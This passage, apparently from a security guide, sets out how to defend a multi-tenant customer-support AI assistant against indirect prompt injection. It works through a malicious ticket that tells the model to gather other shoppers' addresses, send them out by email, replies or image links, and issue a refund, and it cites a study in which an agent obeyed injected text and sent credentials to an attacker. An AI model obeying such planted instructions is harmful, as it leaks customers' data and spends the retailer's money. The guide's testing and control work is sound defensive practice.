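Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide more of the task. With no defence and the standard attack, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the injection in 87.5% of cases where the user had effectively said "do whatever this says", against 43.3% where the user had specified the action and all its details. Only four of the 57 tasks were of the first kind, so the exact gap is uncertain. The help desk can still use the idea. If the instruction is "Refund $45 on order 4417", a rule can compare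 the model's request with it, whereas "sort out this ticket" lets the shopper's text influence what the model does.

These defences still share some weaknesses. An attacker may reach the goal using only actions that the policy already allows, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next thing to test. A label can be wrong at the source, as with pasted text. Rules on actions also don't stop an injection from producing a misleading summary. The hardest tasks to protect may be those in which untrusted text has to determine the action, because the usual solution is to ask the user, and users get tired of being asked.

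### One malicious ticket

Suppose a shopper opens a ticket falsely claiming that a $180 table arrived cracked. The ticket also contains instructions to collect other shoppers' addresses, send them out by any available route and refund the table. A trainee asks the assistant to "sort out this ticket". In the right-hand column, the vendor has adopted the argument checks, the labels and a separate planning model.

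| What the attacker wants | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the model that has the tools | The ticket enters its context directly | A model with no tools reads the ticket and returns a fixed reason, "damaged", and a summary that only people see |
| Collect other shoppers' addresses | Search returns every matching ticket the trainee can open | The session covers only this requester's tickets |
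| Email the addresses to an outside account | The email goes out | The email service rejects the recipient |
| Put the addresses in a ticket reply | The shopper reads them | The reader labels block the reply |
| Put the addresses in an image link | The trainee's browser sends them out | The application removes the image |
| Get a $180 refund | The shared account pays at once | The refund exceeds the trainee's $50 limit, so it goes to a manager |

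Several of the controls overlap. If an engineer forgot to narrow the search, other shoppers' addresses would enter the session, but the email check and the reader labels would still stop those addresses from reaching the attacker.

The manager now has to approve the refund, but the shopper's text can still affect the summary, which might include a claim that the courier confirmed the damage. The approval screen shows the courier's record from the shop, which mentions no damage, next to a note that the summary comes from the shopper's ticket. A manager who compares the summary with the record will ask for a photograph, but one who has already approved 40 refunds that day may read only the summary and approve the $180 refund.

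## Assigning controls to channels and testing the result

Every control costs money, time or usefulness, so the help-desk team needs a way to decide which channels get which controls. For each channel, and each kind of session that reads it, the team can work through five questions in order:

1. Does the session need this text? If not, remove the channel.
2. Can fewer people write to the source? If so, cut the list of writers.
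3. Can code turn the text into fixed values before the model reads it? If so, pass on only those values.
4. If free text remains, which actions and outbound paths could its least trusted writer misuse? Close them while the text is present.
5. Who would bear the harm that is still possible, and have they agreed to it? If they haven't, leave out the action or the whole feature.

The order matters because the first three changes work even if the model follows every instruction it reads. The team should continue to the later questions unless it has removed the channel. For example, turning off automatic publishing keeps shoppers' text out of the help articles, but employees can still add a false refund rule to them.

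Labels, model training and detectors aren't on the list because they only make a successful attack less likely. The team can add them to any channel, but can't count any of them as an answer to a question.

### When a feature should not ship

Microsoft advises teams to decide early which actions a system should never take. The help-desk vendor might choose three: sending one tenant's data to another, showing one shopper's details to another, and refunding more than an order cost. The vendor should hold a feature back if unauthorised text could cause one of these actions and the only controls against it are probabilistic. It should do the same if nobody can identify who writes to a source used in a session that has powerful tools, or if nobody could trace a harmful action afterwards.

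Holding a feature back may only mean removing one tool. An assistant that can't send email can still draft it.

The vendor's managers can accept a risk to the vendor's own money, but a wrongful refund costs the retailer. The retailer's finance manager should therefore decide whether to allow automatic refunds, knowing the most the retailer could lose in a day. Automatic refunds should stay off until the manager has decided.

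It is harder for the retailer to justify accepting the risk of leaks, because the harm falls on shoppers, who have no part in the decision. Data-protection law may also limit what the retailer can accept for them. No tenant can accept the risk of leaks between tenants, because the furniture retailer can't consent for the kitchen supplier. The vendor has to prevent those leaks or drop the feature.

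National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary US practices under which an organisation assesses the risk before deployment and goes ahead only when its leadership is satisfied. In a multi-tenant product, the tenant's leadership has to be satisfied too. The record of each acceptance of the risk should include who agreed, the largest loss they agreed to, and when the agreement expires.

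### Controls for the nine segments

The writers in this table are those who could reach each segment before the controls.

| Segment | Writers | Worst outcome | Required controls | Remaining risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | Vendor's staff | A bad instruction reaches every tenant | A second person reviews each change; no customer text | Reviewers miss a mistake | Search the prompt for customers' markers |
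| 2. Administrator's instructions | Administrators, vendor's support staff | Closed legal tickets leak from a lawyer's session | Employees can see the text; no outbound tools or links in legal sessions | Misleading answers | An administrator tries to extract a closed test ticket |
| 3. Employee's question | The employee; anyone, through pasted text or links | A leak or a wrongful refund | The employee's own limits; links can't submit a message; approval for unusual actions | Employees misuse authority they have | A trainee requests $51; a tester pastes an outsider's text |
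| 4. Ticket body and attachments | Anyone | A leak or a wrongful refund | A model without tools reads them; the session covers one requester; code checks refunds and replies | False claims in summaries | Markers and attack trials in text, files and images |
| 5. Ticket fields | Outsiders, guests, employees | A leak or a wrongful refund | Placeholder for the name; code accepts only five statuses | The assistant can't spot an odd name | Submit a sentence as a status |
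| 6. Help articles | Employees; outsiders, through automatic publishing | A false refund rule reaches many sessions | No automatic publishing; a second employee approves; code sets refund limits | Two employees approve a false rule | A marker in a closed ticket must not reach an article |
| 7. Past summaries | Employees, outsiders | An old complaint causes a leak or a refund | The model that chooses actions never reads them | False claims persist | Close a ticket, then look for its contents in later sessions |
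| 8. Order notes | Outsiders, employees, the shop's supplier | A second refund follows a legitimate one | The connector passes on only listed fields | The assistant can't answer questions about deliveries | Put a marker in a note, then run successful and failed refunds |
| 9. Saved memory | Anyone whose text reached an earlier session | One ticket affects months of sessions | Fixed preferences that the employee chooses | A wrong preference | Plant a note, then open new sessions |

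The three segments added in the inventory also need rows. Ticket-search results need the same controls as the ticket body, and refund results need the same controls as order notes. In the tool definitions, code should use a fixed list to check the refund reasons that administrators enter.

#### The ticket body

The first three questions don't give the team a way to close this channel, because the assistant has to read complaints from anyone about anything. The team therefore has to rely on blocking actions and outbound paths.

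Assigning controls is difficult because a shopper's words should affect some decisions. A report that the table arrived cracked is a good reason to consider a refund, but a dishonest shopper would make the same report to get one. The controls can let the shopper supply a claim while basing the decision on the courier's record and the manager's judgement, but they can't ensure the claim is true.

Employees also have a reason to work around the controls. Suppose a trainee wants to compare a complaint with similar ones before requesting a refund. The wide session that can search old tickets has no refund tool, so the trainee copies its answer into the narrow session that has one. The narrow session receives the answer as the trainee's own message, although dozens of shoppers could have influenced it. The application could offer a button that transfers the answer with its list of writers, but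 can't force employees to use it.

#### Saved memory

A background job writes saved memory, so the team has no form or editor to lock. The channel is easier to close once the team knows what the notes are for. Most might be preferences, such as short replies or answers in French. Employees can choose those on a settings page, which leaves no free text for a shopper to influence. A fact about a customer, such as a request for phone calls instead of email, belongs in the customer's record, where employees can see who wrote it.

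The old notes have no reliable list of writers, so the vendor should delete them or keep them out of the model's context. If the vendor keeps any free-text memory, it should store the identifier of the session that produced each note. When someone finds a malicious ticket, the vendor can then delete every note from sessions that read it, as well as notes from later sessions that read those notes.

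### Testing whether text arrives

The tester puts a different random string, called a marker, in each source field of a test tenant, runs each kind of session, and searches the recorded context of every model call for the markers. If a marker appears in a context where the inventory doesn't list its field, the team has found an unlisted channel. If a marker still appears after the team removed its field from the context, the removal failed.

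Some places to put a test marker are easy to forget, such as file names, error messages and the ends of long fields. Microsoft describes another in a post on detecting prompt abuse, the part of a web address after the # sign. This part never reaches the website's server, so the site's logs don't contain it, but an AI summariser that copies the full address into its prompt also copies whatever an attacker put there. The help-desk tester should include a ticket containing a link with a marker after the #.

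A missing marker is weaker evidence when a model has rewritten the text, because a summary will probably drop a random string. An odd but harmless fact, such as a green parrot painted on the table, is more likely to survive. The tester should repeat the summary several times, because the model may not mention the parrot every time.

The test also has to establish what kind of text gets through. Zhang and colleagues ran the 143 tools that MCPSEC had flagged and recorded the data each tool received from the outside service and the data it returned. Sixteen returned the outside text word for word, and 88 returned it in a changed form that could still carry instructions. Another 20 returned only metadata, and 19 returned no outside data. A tester who finds a marker should therefore try a harmless sentence in the same field to see whether it survives.

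### Testing with two tenants

Patel (2026), chief executive of the security company Redfox Cybersecurity, recommends setting up two test tenants with different markers and trying to retrieve each one's marker from the other. The tests cover every shared store separately:

- **Search:** sign in as one tenant and put the other's identifier in the request, then send no identifier at all.
- **Answer cache:** have one tenant ask about its own marker, then have the other ask a nearly identical question.
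- **Conversations and memory:** request the other tenant's conversation by its identifier, and ask the assistant what it remembers.

Patel's sample script runs three questions against each of five parts of the product, in both directions between two tenants, for a total of 30 attempts. It stops the release if a marker crosses from one tenant to the other.

The script can pass when it shouldn't. It skips requests that fail to connect, and it counts an error page as clean because the page contains no marker. If both test accounts' logins had expired, all 30 attempts would pass. The script should first require each tenant to retrieve its own marker, to confirm that the test works.

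The script also searches only the response. The kitchen supplier's ticket could enter the model's context without being mentioned in the response, so the tester should search the recorded context as well. For a similar reason, Patel suggests checking logs of tool calls when testing for injection.

The help desk needs two more tests. One sends many requests from both tenants at the same time, to catch code that mixes up conversations. The other uses a courier's account that belongs to both tenants, to check that notes from one don't appear in the other.

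### Testing whether the model obeys

Text that reaches a model may still have no effect on it. In a case study, Zhang and colleagues separately tested whether an agent would obey injected instructions, using an isolated browser with fake credentials. When they asked the agent to summarise a web page, it followed an injected instruction and sent the credentials to a server they controlled. The case study shows only that this agent obeyed in this set-up.

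The help-desk team should record arrival, obedience and effect separately for every trial. Suppose it runs 300 attacks through the ticket body:

| Question | Evidence | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Did the text reach the model? | Recorded context | 300 |
| Did the model request the harmful action? | Tool request | 12 |
| Did the action happen? | Payment service's record | 0 |

The model obeyed in 4% of trials, and the refund checks stopped it each time. If the team recorded only the last row, it might wrongly conclude that the model resisted in all 300 trials. If the first row were zero, the team would learn nothing about the model from the trials.

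Only 12 trials exercised the refund checks, but the team can test them without a model by sending forbidden requests straight to the refund service, such as a refund over the limit, a refund on another shopper's order, or two simultaneous refunds.

Every channel that stays open needs its own attack trials, run by testers who can revise an attack after seeing it fail. Testers should switch off one control at a time in the test system, because a strong first control can hide a broken second one. The attack text should stay in that system, which should use fake payments and mailboxes. Connector tests can use a local copy, as in the MCPSEC study.

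### What zero successes prove

Suppose none of 300 independent trials succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true success rate were about 1%, 300 trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. After n trials with no successes, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so the team would need about 3,000 such trials to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single success in 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

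Independent trials are hard to get. If the team wrote ten attacks and ran each one 30 times, it has 300 trials but only ten samples of what an attacker might write. Even if none of the ten ever worked, and we treat them as a random sample, the share of attacks that work could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Even a test with 300 different attacks doesn't measure the risk from kinds of attack that nobody tried. If they were all English sentences in a ticket body, the 1% limit doesn't cover text in an image, another language, or instructions split over four tickets. The trials are good for comparing two versions of the assistant, but they can't justify leaving any "never do" action to the model's judgement.

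### Logging an action back to its writer

Microsoft warns that prompt abuse can leave no obvious trace without proper logging. For every tool request, the help desk should record:

- the employee, tenant and session
- the versions of the model, system prompt and tool definitions
- every segment in the context, with its exact text, source record and possible writers
- the request, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and any approval
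- the receiving service's reference number for the result

The log needs the exact text because the shopper may edit the ticket later. An investigator can then trace a refund to the context behind it and see that one segment came from a particular ticket through the contact form. If a source names a specific author, the log should keep that name beside the list of people who could have written to that source.

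The log only shows which text was present, so to narrow down which text caused the refund, the investigator can replay the request in a test system with one segment removed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so one replay isn't enough. If the model requests the refund in 18 of 50 runs with the ticket and in none of 50 without it, the ticket almost certainly contributed. If an attacker has split the text across several tickets, the investigator may have to remove the tickets in combinations.

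The assistant must not be able to edit the log. The services that run its tools should write the entries, using an account the assistant can't use. To reveal tampering, each entry can include a hash, which is a short value calculated from the entry rᵢ and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the vendor should regularly copy the latest hash to a system with different administrators. The vendor should also compare the log with the payment company's records, which would reveal a refund that bypassed the log.

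A complete log contains text from every tenant, which makes it another shared store to separate and protect. The vendor needs to limit who can read it and set a date for deleting the text. If an AI agent reads the log, the log also needs its own row in that agent's inventory.

Investigators also need a way to stop the damage. Microsoft recommends planning responses such as revoking access or disabling a feature. For the help desk, that means a switch for each tool and each tenant, so the vendor can stop refunds at the furniture retailer without turning off every company's assistant.

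### Changes that reopen the threat model

| Change | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| New connector | Trace every field it returns, read its tool descriptions and run marker tests |
| New tool | List its results, actions and outbound paths, then repeat the five questions for each session that can use it |
| New memory feature | Recalculate the writers and run attacks that span several sessions |
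| Newly shared field | Find the new writers and recalculate every source that copies the field |
| New user role | Check what the role can write to and what its sessions can reach |
| New model version | Repeat the attack trials and check what text the provider adds |

A new model makes the trial results out of date but leaves most of the map of writers intact. A new role makes the map out of date instead, for example if the retailer lets seasonal contractors edit help articles.

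People will sometimes forget to reopen the threat model, so software should enforce some of these triggers. The team can set a release test to fail if the recorded context contains text from an unlisted source or if a tool description differs from the approved copy. A provider can also change a model when the vendor hasn't released anything, so the team should run a small set of attack trials every week. Any change that could increase a tenant's losses should cancel that tenant's earlier acceptance of the risk.

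### What OWASP and NIST guidance leaves to the vendor

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, and NIST, the US standards agency, don't require private vendors to keep a map of who can put text into a model's context. Their guidance is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes it binding.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* includes material on threat modelling and separate tests for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, its first version dates from November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. The vendor can use the tests as a checklist, but a general guide won't cover details specific to this shop, such as the delivery note it returns after a refund.

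NIST's most relevant project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is unfinished. It will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. The plan includes overlays for language-model assistants and for agents, but the project page, last updated on 20 October, has only an annotated outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, which is open for comment until 18 December and is meant to inform later practice guides.

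NIST's principles for agent identity come closer to the controls in the help-desk table. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for minimal, revocable access, for keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions, and for a tamper-evident record the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The principles support checking refunds in code, but the vendor still has to work out that a shopper can write to a past summary.

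The newest incident guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. That definition excludes cases where an assistant follows a shopper's injected instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A vendor that adopts the practices should add prompt injection to its own list of reportable incidents.

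According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering new log-management guidance that would cover provenance and forensic evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop also wanted contracts to cover incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities. The help-desk vendor can put both in its contracts now, including how soon it will report an incident and which log entries it will hand over. Without those entries, the retailer may not know which shoppers to warn.
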